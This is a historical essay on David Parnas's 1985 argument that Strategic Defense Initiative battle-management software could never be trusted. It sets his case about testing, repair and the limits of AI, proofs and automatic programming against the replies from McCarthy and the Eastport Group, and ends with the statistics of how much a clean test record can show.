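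The letter came with eight short essays, which Parnas had tried to keep free of jargon. On 2 July he sent copies to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, because he thought the President should know. Mohr's report appeared in the *New York Times* on 12 July. Two days later the *Los Angeles Times* described the resignation as the first known by a scientist hired by SDIO. In September Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff passed the letter and essays to John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, who had taken an interest in the software. *American Scientist* published the essays that autumn, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted them in December as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

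On 3 December, Parnas told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the software would be open to catastrophic failure and that there would be very little chance to test it realistically. His testimony appears in the committee's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986), which covers five days of hearings. Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that two scientists from Pentagon advisory panels vigorously disputed his claims.

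The Pentagon could not easily dismiss Parnas as an opponent of weapons. He was an American citizen with a secret clearance, had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, and had worked on software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. Parnas (1987) recalled in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* that his first job for the Navy was to review the design of a new computer, and that he thought the design so bad that he helped to get the project cancelled. In his resignation letter he wrote that he had never objected to defence work and that his conclusions came from the peculiarities of SDI.

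Parnas's politics did change. By January 1987 he wanted no more contracts with the US military, although he still thought some weapons were legitimate, such as precise ones that spared bystanders. To his surprise, the Navy had not cancelled his existing contracts.

### Why tests show so little

The essays begin by observing that people who buy a bridge or a radio can reasonably expect the design to be right, while software often reaches its users with serious faults, and attempts to improve it sometimes make it worse. Parnas thought even the best programmers had this trouble, though outsiders tend to blame bad ones. He traced much of it to a difference between the mathematics of software and that of other engineered products.

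Engineers describe most traditional machines with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. If a beam bends by two millimetres under one load and by four under twice the load, an engineer can be fairly sure how far it will bend under a load in between. A few tests can therefore cover all the cases between the tested ones, provided engineers also check that every part stays within its normal working range.

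Software that works correctly at two input values may still fail at a value between them, because it moves between separate states and a tiny change in the input can make it follow different instructions. Suppose a tracking program should ignore any object slower than 2,000 metres a second, and the programmer types 2,900 by mistake. Tests at 1,500 and 3,000 metres a second would both give the right result, but the program would fail to track a warhead travelling at 2,500.

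When machines had only a few states, engineers could make up for the missing mathematics by testing every one. A modern computer chip has too many states for that, but it consists largely of copies of the same small circuits, and its makers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Programs also have an enormous number of states, but they rarely have this repetitive structure. Parnas considered this difference fundamental and did not expect better technology to remove it.

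He gave no figures for the number of states, but it grows very quickly. Sixty independent yes-or-no conditions are already too many to test in full, and with 100 there are

2^100 ≈ 1.27 × 10^30

possible combinations. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 1.27 × 10^21 seconds to try them all, or some 40 trillion years. Battle-management software would have far more than 100 conditions.

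Programmers can partly solve this problem by dividing the program into modules. If the 100 conditions fall into ten modules of ten conditions each, and the modules never affect one another, a tester needs only 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 tests. Parnas was a leading advocate of building software this way, and he thought it clearly helped. But the modules of a real program do affect one another, and the surprises come from combinations that nobody thought about. He also reported that well-structured programs were still very rare.

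Mathematical logic can describe discontinuous functions. Many researchers hoped it would do for software what calculus had done for mechanical engineering, but so far it had not. The formulas describing a program were often harder to understand than the program itself, and most programmers were not trained to use them.

Parnas slightly overstated how predictable older kinds of engineering are, since a column under a slowly growing load can also buckle without much warning. A more serious problem is that if the number of states alone made software untrustworthy, people should not trust practically any useful program. Such programs have more states than anyone could ever test, yet people trust them with their savings and their telephone calls. To argue against SDI in particular, Parnas also had to explain how other software becomes good enough, which he did in his essay on conventional programming.

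### How ordinary programs become usable

A teacher once described the usual method of programming to Parnas as "think like a computer". The programmer writes down what the computer should do first, then what it should do next, and so on to the end. This works for very small programs, but larger ones have to branch on conditions the programmer can't know in advance, or repeat some of their steps, which creates many routes to the same point. The programmer has to remember all of them, as well as what each stored number means on each route. Sooner or later the programmer forgets something, and correcting the mistake may create another.

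Programs that respond to several outside events at once are harder to think through, because the events can arrive in any order. When several computers work together, there is no single sequence of steps to follow. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle flight that could not start because an unlucky combination of sequences occurred in its computers, despite extensive testing.

Parnas had studied many programs in practical use, and he found that the structure of every substantial one followed the expected order of execution. He wrote that professionals learned better methods but went back to the old one when they wrote the actual code.

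Parnas explained that so much software is reliable enough to use because programming is "a trial and error craft". Nobody expects a program to be right the first time. Programmers spend at least as long testing and correcting it as they spent writing it, and they release it when they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management. Users then run into the remaining errors, learn to avoid them and wait for the next version.

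On this account, people trust a large program because it has held up in use, even though nobody has examined more than a tiny fraction of its states. Real use exercises the states that matter most to users, so repairs accumulate there. This answers the objection about savings and telephones, but it also means that the case against SDI depends on showing that its software could never be used and repaired in the same way.

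### Six properties of battle-management software

Parnas made that case in the second essay, where he listed six properties of the software and drew a consequence from each.

1. Nobody would know exactly how the targets and decoys behaved until the battle began. Programmers cannot write fire-control software without assumptions about the enemy's weapons, because these determine how the program recognises a target, how often it takes a measurement and how it filters out noise. If the enemy could change some of these characteristics on the day, the software was likely to contain "subtle but fatal errors".

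2. The computers, sensors and weapons would form a network under attack, and nobody could predict which parts would survive or how well the links between them would work. Engineers had made some progress with programs that keep going when parts fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which failures to expect, where failures were rare and independent of one another, where the system had capacity to spare, and where a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold for the shield.

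3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it. After even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft, the Navy tested it on the ground and then in flights that came close to battle conditions, and errors still turned up in combat. According to Parnas, nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive realistic testing, a claim for which other engineers soon offered counterexamples.

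4. The battle would be over before anyone could repair the program. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam technicians wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. Parnas thought software became reliable only through such corrections. In the typescript he sent to the Pentagon, he wrote that there would be no opportunity for them in a "30 minute war".

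5. The program would have to meet absolute deadlines, with a workload that depended on the attacker. In practice, programmers meet such deadlines by planning for the heaviest load in advance. A computer that takes a millisecond to update one track, and must update every track once a second, can follow 1,000 objects, but it falls behind with 1,200. Parnas saw no way to work out the worst case, so nobody could be confident that the answers would arrive in time.

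6. The shield would include many kinds of sensor and weapon, each with large programs of its own, and different groups would keep changing them for years after deployment. Experience showed that software became harder to build as it grew and as the number of separately changing parts and connections between them increased. Ten subsystems can have up to 45 direct connections, and twenty can have 190. All the cost estimates implied the largest software project anyone had ever attempted.

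Some of these properties matter more than others. Better computers would make the deadlines easier to meet, at least until the attacker added more decoys. Size and constant change make a project harder but not hopeless. The lack of a realistic test and of any time for repairs is much more damaging, because testing and repair were how other large programs had become usable. The attacker's freedom to choose how to attack makes this worse, because SDIO's simulations, however many it ran, would contain its own guesses about the attack.

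Parnas later applied the point about independent failures to the shield as a whole. The Pentagon's figure of ten warheads landing out of 10,000 assumed three independent layers, each letting through a tenth of the warheads that reached it. At a Stanford University debate on 19 December 1985, which CPSR member Dave Caulkins described in the *Arms-Discussion Digest* (1985), Parnas objected that nobody had shown the layers to be independent and that they probably were not. If a shared fault made each layer let through half instead, 1,250 warheads would land.

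### Proposed remedies

SDIO could accept that all this was true in 1985 and still hope that research would produce something better. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel in August, reported in Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985) that the remaining members did not think existing techniques could produce the software outlined in the Fletcher Study. Parnas therefore wrote an essay on each of the four developments people mentioned most often.

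#### Better software engineering

Parnas's most direct evidence was about software engineering. In 1977 the Naval Research Laboratory and the Naval Weapons Center asked him to show that the methods academics recommended would work on real military software by producing a second version of the A-7's navigation and weapon-delivery program. The job was supposed to take two to four years, but his team was still working on it in 1985.

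The team tried to write down everything the program had to do before designing it. They then divided it into modules, each hiding one design decision from the others, so that programmers could later change that decision without affecting the other modules. They specified each module precisely before writing its code. Parnas considered this work a success, and other projects had copied the documents. But the team had not yet shown that it would produce reliable code that fit in the aircraft's computer and ran fast enough.

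They also learned that each of the rules was "easier to pronounce than to carry out". Writing a complete list of requirements means making decisions that people often cannot make until they have a working system to play with. Dividing a program into good modules requires knowing in advance which design decisions will be difficult. For instance, the team had wanted to confine the mathematical model of the earth's shape to one module, so that the rest of the program would not depend on it, but this proved unexpectedly hard because nobody had done it before. Parnas concluded that even sound methods depend on experience with similar systems, and no one had experience with a system like SDI.

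Parnas also expected little from new programming languages or better tools, since his team had not found the lack of them a major obstacle. "I am not a modest man," he wrote, but he said he could not build the SDI software even with unlimited resources, and he did not expect twenty years of research to change this.

The A-7 project is good evidence, although it is a single case and projects can run late for many reasons. Parnas had strong incentives to report that the methods worked, because they were largely his own and he was describing their limits to an office with a lot of money to spend on software research.

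#### Artificial intelligence

Parnas complained that people used "artificial intelligence" for two different things, which he called AI-1 and AI-2. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is programming with human specialists' rules of thumb, the technique behind expert systems. A program that recognises speech by calculating probabilities would be only AI-1, while one that uses rules of thumb on a problem with a known exact solution would be only AI-2.

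Success in one kind of AI does not carry over to the other. Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1, but it solved specific problems by ordinary scientific methods and offered no general technique that SDIO could borrow for a different problem. AI-2 did offer a general technique, but he considered it dangerous because the rules that people give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers add another rule whenever they find a case that the old ones do not cover, and they end up with a program whose behaviour nobody can predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional ones.

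Parnas wrote that discussions of expert systems always cited the same success, a program that worked out configurations for VAX computers. He suspected that a conventional program would have done this better, and he had read that the expert system had become a nightmare to maintain.

His most telling objection was that building an expert system requires an expert, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at objects in ballistic flight. CPSR had earlier argued that specialists cannot write down all they know, but for this part of missile defence there might be no specialists to ask. The objection applies only to programs built from human rules, however, and does not address what a machine might learn from measurements.

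#### Automatic programming

Some people hoped that computers would write the software themselves from a description of what it should do. Parnas replied that "automatic programming" had always been a flattering name for programming in a more convenient language. In the 1940s Saul Gorn, who worked at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, wrote a paper on whether automatic programming was feasible. Programmers then punched holes in paper tape by hand, and Gorn's system would let them type a short code and have the machine punch the holes.

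Such improvements had spared programmers a lot of detail and made their work more reliable, but Parnas saw a dilemma in going much further. If the description given to the computer sets out the steps of a solution, writing it is already programming, and if it does not, the resulting program is usually far too slow for a system with strict deadlines. People also make mistakes in descriptions, just as they do in programs. For SDI, nobody had the information to write a trustworthy description.

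#### Mathematical proof

Formal verification aims to prove a program correct without testing each of its states. Parnas agreed that researchers could do this for small programs, but the ones he had seen were well under 500 lines long and did neatly defined mathematical tasks. One Air Force estimate for SDI was 24.61 million lines, nearly 50,000 times the length of a 500-line program. Horning heard panel members mention this estimate with contempt.

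The main problem was SDI's lack of a specification that anyone could rely on, rather than its size. Parnas independently reached the same conclusion that Brian Smith reached in Budapest that summer. Smith's argument applied to every program that acts on the world, while Parnas was writing about a system whose designers would have to specify the behaviour of an enemy.

Parnas also raised practical difficulties with proving the software correct. Mathematicians sometimes publish proofs with errors in them, and a proof is most reliable when it is short and many people have read it carefully. A proof of even part of the SDI software would be long, and probably only its author would read it. The most practical proof techniques applied to programs that do one thing at a time. He had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and an SDI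 system under attack would have to cope with many such failures. He wrote that he would not know what a proof of the SDI software meant if someone gave him one.

These four essays are less conclusive than the argument about testing because they rest on Parnas's expert judgement of what research was likely to deliver, which could be wrong. But two of his objections don't depend on the state of research in 1985. Even with better methods of writing or proving programs, developers would not know how an enemy would attack, and they would not have the experience that comes from using the system.

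### Research for its own sake

In the last essay, Parnas responded to people who had told him privately that the software could not be built but that SDI should continue because it would fund good research. He noted the moral problem that the public and Congress were spending the money because of the hope they had been offered, but he did not pursue it, saying he was no expert on such questions.

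Parnas also described waste he had seen as a consultant. The Navy had spent millions of dollars on a computer design without technical merit, expensive reports had gone straight onto a shelf, and several groups had done almost the same work without knowing of one another. Contractors used approaches they thought unwise because their customers asked for them, while the customers assumed that the contractors believed in those approaches.

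Parnas blamed the people who chose the projects. He argued that good judges of applied research need to have done successful research or built real systems, and that most of the Pentagon's funding officials had done neither. They had no time to study the long proposals they received, so they asked people they knew. He thought SDIO was also too busy promoting its programme to judge the research in it. He wanted teams of successful researchers and experienced engineers to select the work, outside SDI.

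This essay answers the defence that SDI was worth having even if the shield failed, although it relies on Parnas's recollections rather than a systematic comparison of research programmes. It does not bear on whether the software would work, since an inefficient agency might still produce a good program, and even an excellent agency could not test its program in a nuclear war beforehand.

### "Cannot be built" and "cannot be trusted"

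Newspapers reported that Parnas thought the task impossible, and his own statements supported this. He wrote in the published version of the essays that certain properties made the software "unattainable", and he told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't believe anybody is going to build this thing."

Elsewhere he made a more careful claim. The essay on the six properties ends with the statement that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". When Mohr interviewed him in July, Parnas said the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". In August John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who taught at Stanford, complained that critics were invoking the authority of computer science to claim that nobody could write and debug the program. In a reply that Neumann circulated, Parnas said he had never argued this. He held the "much weaker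 and safer" position that nobody could know that the program had been debugged.

Parnas's premises support the claim that the software could not be trusted, but not the stronger claim that it would fail. They concern what people can find out beforehand: tests cover too few cases, simulations contain the designers' guesses, proofs need a specification that nobody can check, and no earlier battle provides any experience. If twenty teams each wrote a complete version, one might work perfectly on the day, but nobody could tell in advance which one it was, or whether there was one at all.

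Other large programs have nearly always contained serious errors when people first used them, so a missile shield that got its first real use in a nuclear war would probably contain some too. At Stanford, Parnas asserted flatly that human beings cannot build software that is right before they test it. This is a reasonable generalisation from experience, but it makes failure likely rather than certain, and a system with errors may still destroy many missiles.

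The resignation letter is easier to defend than the newspaper headlines because it was about SDI's goals. Reagan had asked for a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete. A country can give up its nuclear deterrent only if it is confident that the shield will work, so even a working shield would not be enough if nobody had reason to trust it. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that without trust, the United States could not abandon deterrence. Showing that nobody could trust the software was therefore enough to show that the project would fail to meet Reagan's goal.

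Parnas also thought an untrusted shield could do harm. Caulkins reported in the Arms-Discussion Digest that Parnas told the Stanford audience the United States would keep its missiles and behave as if the shield were not there. But the Soviet Union could not safely assume the shield would fail, so it would have to plan as though it worked. The United States would then face the Soviet response to a working shield without having one it could rely on. Parnas's knowledge of software gave him no special authority on strategy or on how Soviet planners would react.

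If a shield only had to make an attacker unsure of success, or protect some of the missile silos, its owner could tolerate considerable doubt about the software. Parnas judged the project against what the President promised in March 1983, and his conclusion is strongest when applied to that promise.

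## The case made by the defenders of SDI software

Commander James Offutt, the officer to whom Parnas had addressed his resignation, gave SDIO's first public reply. He conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not produce reliable software for the shield. But SDIO had asked Parnas and the other panel members to look for techniques that would. Offutt said SDI was "a research program". He wanted realistic testing and was convinced that computer simulation of possible events could provide it.

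Others told the Los Angeles Times that Parnas had judged too hastily, because nobody had fully developed the concept yet. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology who stayed on the panel, said he was not convinced that SDI was either feasible or infeasible.

This argument answers anyone who relied only on the state of programming in 1985. Governments can sensibly pay for research without knowing how it will turn out, and the decision on deployment was still years away. The argument is weaker against Parnas's points about testing and repair, which did not depend on the programming methods of the day. Offutt's hopes for testing rested on simulation.

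### McCarthy's letters and the telephone network

John McCarthy was less guarded than Offutt. On 14 July 1985, two days after Mohr's report appeared, McCarthy (1985) emailed a contact at the Livermore weapons laboratory. He offered to tell "any suitable forum" that no law of computer science prevented people from debugging even very complicated programs. That evening he proposed that researchers at Stanford think about how to verify the SDI software. He wanted only people who already favoured SDI, because others might just illustrate the proverb "Where there's a will to fail, obstacles can be found".

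McCarthy wrote several drafts of his argument over a few weeks, the earliest of which are in *Computing for SDI* (1985). They begin by noting that nobody yet knew what the software would have to do, since this depended on sensors and weapons that were still at the research stage. The critics could therefore offer only general arguments about large programs. McCarthy replied that no principle of computer science limits the size of program that people can make reliable, and that if the job turned out to be very demanding, computer scientists could develop better methods while others worked on the hardware.

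McCarthy proposed two substitutes for a live test. Programmers could build a simulated environment more demanding than they expected the real one to be, and they could prove parts of the program correct and have a computer check the proofs. A proof about a program that acts on the outside world requires a formal description of that world, so he wanted the simulation in a form the proofs could use. He also recognised that models of enemy weapons would be uncertain and that the software would have to adapt.

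He remarked in these notes that Soviet devices for getting past the shield would also depend on programs that were hard to debug. The point deserved more space, since Soviet engineers could not rehearse a nuclear war either.

McCarthy's main evidence was the software AT&T used for electronic telephone switching. In the first drafts, he described it as about as long as the 10 million instructions estimated for SDI, and more complex. He wrote that it had worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. Robert Jastrow, a physicist and one of SDI's main scientific defenders, then gathered some facts about the program. In a draft letter dated 31 July, McCarthy (1985) said it had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with 6 to 10 million instructions and 4,500 interconnections for SDI. This fivefold increase within days suggests that he did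 not know the program well when he first relied on it. Even with the right figures, the comparison supports his case only if switching telephone calls is similar to fighting a nuclear war in the relevant respects.

These texts are all drafts, and the letters McCarthy sent may have been worded differently. On 31 July he said that Jastrow was asking the office of SDIO's manager, Abrahamson, where to send the letter. A week later he passed on the addresses of Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson. On 12 September he wrote in Neumann's forum on computer risks that he had made his point in letters to three congressmen at Jastrow's suggestion (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985, *RISKS-1.10*).

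McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft for a joint statement, is more cautious. It acknowledges that some large software projects had failed, and attributes success to a clear plan, adequate management, sufficient resources and basic technical feasibility. McCarthy was replying here to Anthony Ralston, whom the journal *Science* had quoted as seeing no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. McCarthy was right that computer science establishes no such limit. But Parnas had not appealed to one. He had claimed that nobody could know the program had been debugged, which the drafts barely address.

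Two years later, McCarthy (1987) came closer to an answer in a letter to the *Stanford Daily*. He wrote that the shield might work perfectly in an attack even if it still contained bugs, because the bugs left in a well-tested program were unlikely to show up in a single attack. Parnas had objected that a short war would leave no time to repair the software, but McCarthy considered the shortness an advantage because a short battle would use only a small part of what the program could do.

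The defenders have a point that a program can be reliable even if nobody has found every bug. If it fails in one out of 1,000 simulated attacks, and the real attack is like the simulated ones, its chance of failure is about one in 1,000. But the enemy chooses the real attack, and the estimate depends on how closely that attack resembles the simulated ones.

The letter also suggested that programming had caused only a small share of the delays, costs and disasters in space projects, so SDI could put far more resources into it than earlier projects had needed. McCarthy admitted that this was an impression and that he knew of no systematic study.

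### An imperfect shield as a deterrent

McCarthy had written in his first notes that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." In the September statement he said that complete protection would be great and partial protection good, because the existing balance of terror was bad. He conceded that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps nobody could be sure of it.

That concession comes close to Parnas's own position, but McCarthy used it to answer the fear that the Soviet Union would attack before the United States could finish the shield. He argued that each side had always had some temptation to strike before the other deployed a new weapon, but that neither had come close to doing so. One reason was that nobody could be certain how much difference the weapon would make, so waiting looked better than attacking. Parnas, by contrast, expected the same uncertainty to provoke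 a Soviet response.

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, argued along similar lines in its December report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It did not expect the first deployments, in the 1990s, to provide a near-perfect defence. They would be useful mainly for stopping enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Countermeasures would also have drawbacks for the Soviet Union, since a missile that carries decoys has less room for warheads. The panel thought that by the decade from 2000 to 2010 a shield could be good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably assured of success. The United States would then "no longer need to depend solely" on its own missiles for deterrence.

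The word "solely" implies that the United States would keep its missiles under this plan, so the panel was defending a more modest goal than the one Parnas had judged. John Shore, writing in the same issue of the risks forum as McCarthy, agreed with Parnas that nobody could establish that SDI worked, so he thought it absurd to promise to dismantle American missiles in return for it. But he did not think an attacker bent on total destruction would find a working shield easy to get around.

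### The Eastport Group's loosely coordinated defence

Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute chaired the Eastport Group, and Seitz did much of the work of turning its members' chapters into a report. The other members came from Princeton, Berkeley, industry and the Office of Naval Research. The group met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and concluded that the computers and battle-management software were within reach of technologies "that could be developed within the next several years". It also called battle management "the paramount strategic defense problem".

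Parts of the report closely matched Parnas's own arguments. The group stated that all useful systems of any complexity contain software errors, and that there were "relatively inflexible limits" on the complexity and reliability of software. It did not expect automatic programming, formal verification or AI to be sufficient. SDIO had commissioned ten studies of possible designs for the shield. The group judged the designs it reviewed infeasible because they required excessively sophisticated software and nobody could test them adequately. The contractors had worked out the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an add-on that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total.

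The group wanted to simplify the software's task by changing the design of the shield. It argued that many of the difficulties came from trying to coordinate everything. The Fletcher Study had used an idealised model in which every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to its work, including a file that tracked every object in the battle. The study offered this model as a baseline for estimating how much computing a defence would need and warned readers not to treat it as a design manual, but the contractors copied it anyway. In such a system, every part relies on the same rapidly changing records, and an error in them can disable the whole defence.

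The group saw no need for such records. A bank has to keep one consistent account of all its transactions, because losing even the smallest makes the total wrong, but a missile defence can lose one track and go on fighting. A weapon in orbit also has no immediate use for information from the other side of the world. The group assumed that each weapon could reach about 2,000 kilometres, which would let a platform cover about 2.5 per cent of the earth's surface.

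The group also observed that targets move very slowly compared with the signals that report them. An object at orbital speed travels about one metre in the time light takes to cover 40 kilometres, so platforms near one another can exchange measurements quickly enough to act together. Coordination over longer distances takes longer, but more time is available because a distant missile needs time to arrive. The group concluded that only neighbouring platforms need fast, detailed coordination.

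Its proposed defence would work roughly like this:

1. Several sensor and weapon platforms, within a few hundred kilometres of one another, form a "battle group". Its membership changes as their orbits carry them around the earth.
2. When missiles rise, the group combines the views from its sensors to get more accurate tracks, updating them about every 10 milliseconds.
3. It sends a condensed report to a higher level, which combines the reports of many groups into a picture of the whole attack. This picture might change about once a second.
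4. The human command authority decides whether to release the weapons. It can arm some groups and leave others unarmed.
5. The weapon platforms then choose their own targets from local data, without waiting for detailed orders.

The structure resembles an army, in which a general does not direct each soldier's movements. Some coordination would remain:

| Task | Coordination under the Eastport proposal |
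|---|---|
| Releasing weapons | Tight and central |
| Combining measurements from several sensors | Tight, but only within a small area |
| Choosing midcourse targets so that no area faces too many warheads at the end | Loose, over large areas |
| Dividing up the rising missiles among weapon platforms | Little or none |

The choice in the last row makes the defence less efficient. If platforms choose their own targets, two may fire at the same missile while another escapes. A preliminary analysis, with some simulations, suggested that this would require only about 20 per cent more shots than perfect coordination. The group expected designers to be tempted to save those shots with cleverer software, because weapons cost so much more than programs. It urged SDIO to resist, or the country might end up with a cheaper system that did not work. If the 20 per cent estimate is right, accepting the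 extra shots in exchange for simpler software seems worthwhile.

#### Testing the parts

The main benefit was supposed to be in testing. The group accepted that nobody could hold a full-scale test short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's offensive missiles. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to succeed in a war, because a fault in one does not generally cause a fault in another. They could make the same inference about battle groups that worked independently. SDIO could test each battle group separately, and if each one worked, the whole system would work too.

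The group proposed continuing these tests after deployment by feeding simulated data to platforms in orbit and calculating what their weapons would have done. It also wanted several competing simulators, independent researchers to check them, and "red teams" to invent attacks. If carried out with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse", simulation could largely replace traditional testing.

Some errors would remain, so the software would have to tolerate them. Modules would check one another's results and attach a margin of error to important figures. A report of 600 launches, give or take 4, could come only from sensors that largely agreed, and might justify activating the defence. A margin of 400 would mean that something was wrong.

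The report concluded that the software was within reach, but it is less confident in places. The group held that giving priority to certain warheads in midcourse would substantially reduce the number that got through, but admitted that this was difficult to test directly and would have to rely on simulation. It also listed, among the questions that simulation still had to answer, whether anyone could "design, implement, and test" the software to the necessary standard of performance and reliability.

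### The debate at MIT

In October 1985, before the report came out, Seitz and Cohen defended this approach in a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the question "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" Their opponents were Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had written *Computer Power and Human Reason*. CPSR sponsored the debate, and its Boston chapter recorded it on video.

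Michael Dertouzos, the moderator, began by describing what the shield would have to do. Some of the audience laughed when he said that planners wanted "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, according to *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), an article about using the debate in teaching. Computer scientists would have seen the difficulty at once. If many computers hold copies of records that keep changing, the copies will disagree while updates travel between them. The Eastport Group also rejected this requirement, so neither side in the debate was defending it.

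Parnas spoke first. Bowyer reports in *Video Review* that he said of SDI that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed" and argued that it would leave the United States in a weaker position. By confidence in a system, Parnas meant roughly what drivers feel when they turn the key and expect the car to start. Weizenbaum added that nobody can write software for a system whose specification cannot be known in advance. McCarthy reported in September that Weizenbaum also objected to SDI as a technological solution to a moral problem. McCarthy replied that moral progress had been very slow, and that people had partly solved moral problems mainly where they could turn them into technical ones, as with contraception.

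Seitz argued that the feasibility of the software depended much more on the design of the whole system than on programming technique, and he outlined a modular hierarchy of the kind the panel favoured. Cohen replied to points in the essays Parnas had circulated, and suggested that "maybe we can make size be an asset rather than a liability". He also cited the space shuttle as a system that depended on large, complex software. Parnas answered that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, but the president cannot ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

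Parnas replied that the new architecture made no difference, because whatever anyone built, and however they built it, there would be no way to test that it met the requirements. He also said that his argument did not depend on the size of the software, so dividing the shield into smaller pieces would not answer it. A battle group would still face its first real attack in a war, with software based on guesses about what the enemy would do.

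Bowyer considers Parnas's argument essentially correct and thinks Seitz did not refute it. In an admittedly oversimplified summary, Parnas says "We can't test it" and Seitz replies "We can build it". The summary may be fair to Seitz's talk but is unfair to the panel, whose report explains how tests of small parts might justify confidence in the whole.

Jonathan Jacky, who opposed SDI and covered the debate for CPSR's newsletter, recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the national press, including the *New York Times*, reported on it. The audience's laughter shows some scepticism about SDI's plans, but it does not show which speakers persuaded the audience.

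Parnas and the panel agreed that nobody could stage a full-scale test, that large programs contain errors, and that no single new programming method would rescue the project. The panel also rejected the contractors' designs, the only ones SDIO had shown it.

### Where the two sides parted

The defenders and Parnas held the shield to different standards, and they also tended to mean different things by an imperfect shield. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads, a shield that always let 20 per cent through would allow 2,000 to land. A shield that stopped everything four times out of five and failed completely the fifth time would also let through 2,000 on average, but when it failed all 10,000 would land. The Eastport Group hoped that its design would keep failures small and local, as in the first case, while Parnas worried about complete failure, as in the second.

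Either shield might deter an attacker who needs to be sure of success. The difference between them matters far more to the country being defended, especially if its leaders rely on the shield. McCarthy replied that no strategy offers perfect safety, which is true, but the leaders still would not know which kind of imperfect shield they have.

The two sides disagreed about what a simulated battle can reveal. In a simulation, engineers can overload the system, cut its communications, destroy half its platforms and test whether the software keeps up. McCarthy was right that they could make such conditions worse than those of a real attack. But a harder test is not necessarily more realistic, and software that copes with ten times the expected number of decoys may still fail against a few decoys of a kind its designers never imagined.

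The Eastport Group knew this, and wrote that enemy countermeasures were hard to predict with great confidence and that new sensors commonly produced surprises when first used. Its red teams would probably have found some of the gaps, and comparing several simulators would have exposed mistakes that only one team had made. But neither method could reveal a false assumption about Soviet weapons that everyone shared. The group also wanted an "open system", whose parts SDIO could change quickly, but that would help only if someone noticed the mistake before a war.

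This weakens the comparison with offensive missiles. A missile's test flight is fairly similar to its flight in a war, so the 20 trials may reveal a design flaw. But a battle group could pass 20 simulated battles and still have a flaw, common to every group, that only a real enemy would expose.

Decentralisation protects against faults that spread. If radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion wiped out one platform's data, the others could carry on while it rebuilt its records from new measurements. But decentralisation does not protect against a common-mode failure, in which the same fault disables many parts at once. If every group runs the same program, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest.

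The Eastport Group proposed that different companies build different groups within the system, each with its own hardware and software, so that they would be unlikely to repeat one another's errors. This is a real improvement on identical copies, but the companies would still have to follow common communication rules and would probably work from the same intelligence about Soviet missiles. The Eastport Group recommended research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and acknowledged that such a tendency would count against running several versions of a program side by side.

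Martin Moore, another contributor to the September issue of the risks forum, had earlier calculated the reliability of a shield on the assumption that its platforms failed independently. Herbert Lin of MIT objected that if one failed, others probably would too. Moore accepted this and calculated how many of 100 platforms would respond correctly after one had suffered a failure that the others might share. If each of the others had a 70 per cent chance of failing in the same way, there was only about an even chance that 30 or more would respond correctly. At 90 per cent, the chance that even 20 would do so fell below one in 500. If the platforms instead failed independently at a rate of 10 per cent, about 90 of the 100 would work. Moore wrote that he hadn't "a clue" how common shared failures would be compared with independent ones.

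## Can a system be trusted before its first real use?

Nobody in 1985 knew how often the parts of a missile shield would fail together, or how well a clean record in simulated battles would predict performance in a real one. Engineers can use statistics to work out how many tests they would need and what the tests would have to be like, but statistics can't supply those two missing figures.

### What a clean test record shows

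Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all battles, and engineers put it through n independent tests that resemble those battles. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run happen less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean tests, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent.

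| Reliability to be shown, with 95 per cent confidence | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 29 |
| 99 per cent | 299 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 |

A single failure greatly increases the number of tests required. With one failure in the series, engineers would need 473 tests to show 99 per cent reliability.

These figures hold only if the tests come from the same range of situations as real use and nobody changes the program along the way. The second condition is hard to meet because the purpose of testing is to find and correct errors. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in its 1988 study of SDI that a modified component is no longer the same component, so the old failure data do not apply to it. Strictly, the count returns to zero after every correction. Engineers will reasonably carry over some confidence from the previous version, but how much is a matter of judgement.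 New Soviet countermeasures would also force changes to a missile shield's program, so the Soviet Union would partly control how often the Americans had to restart the count.

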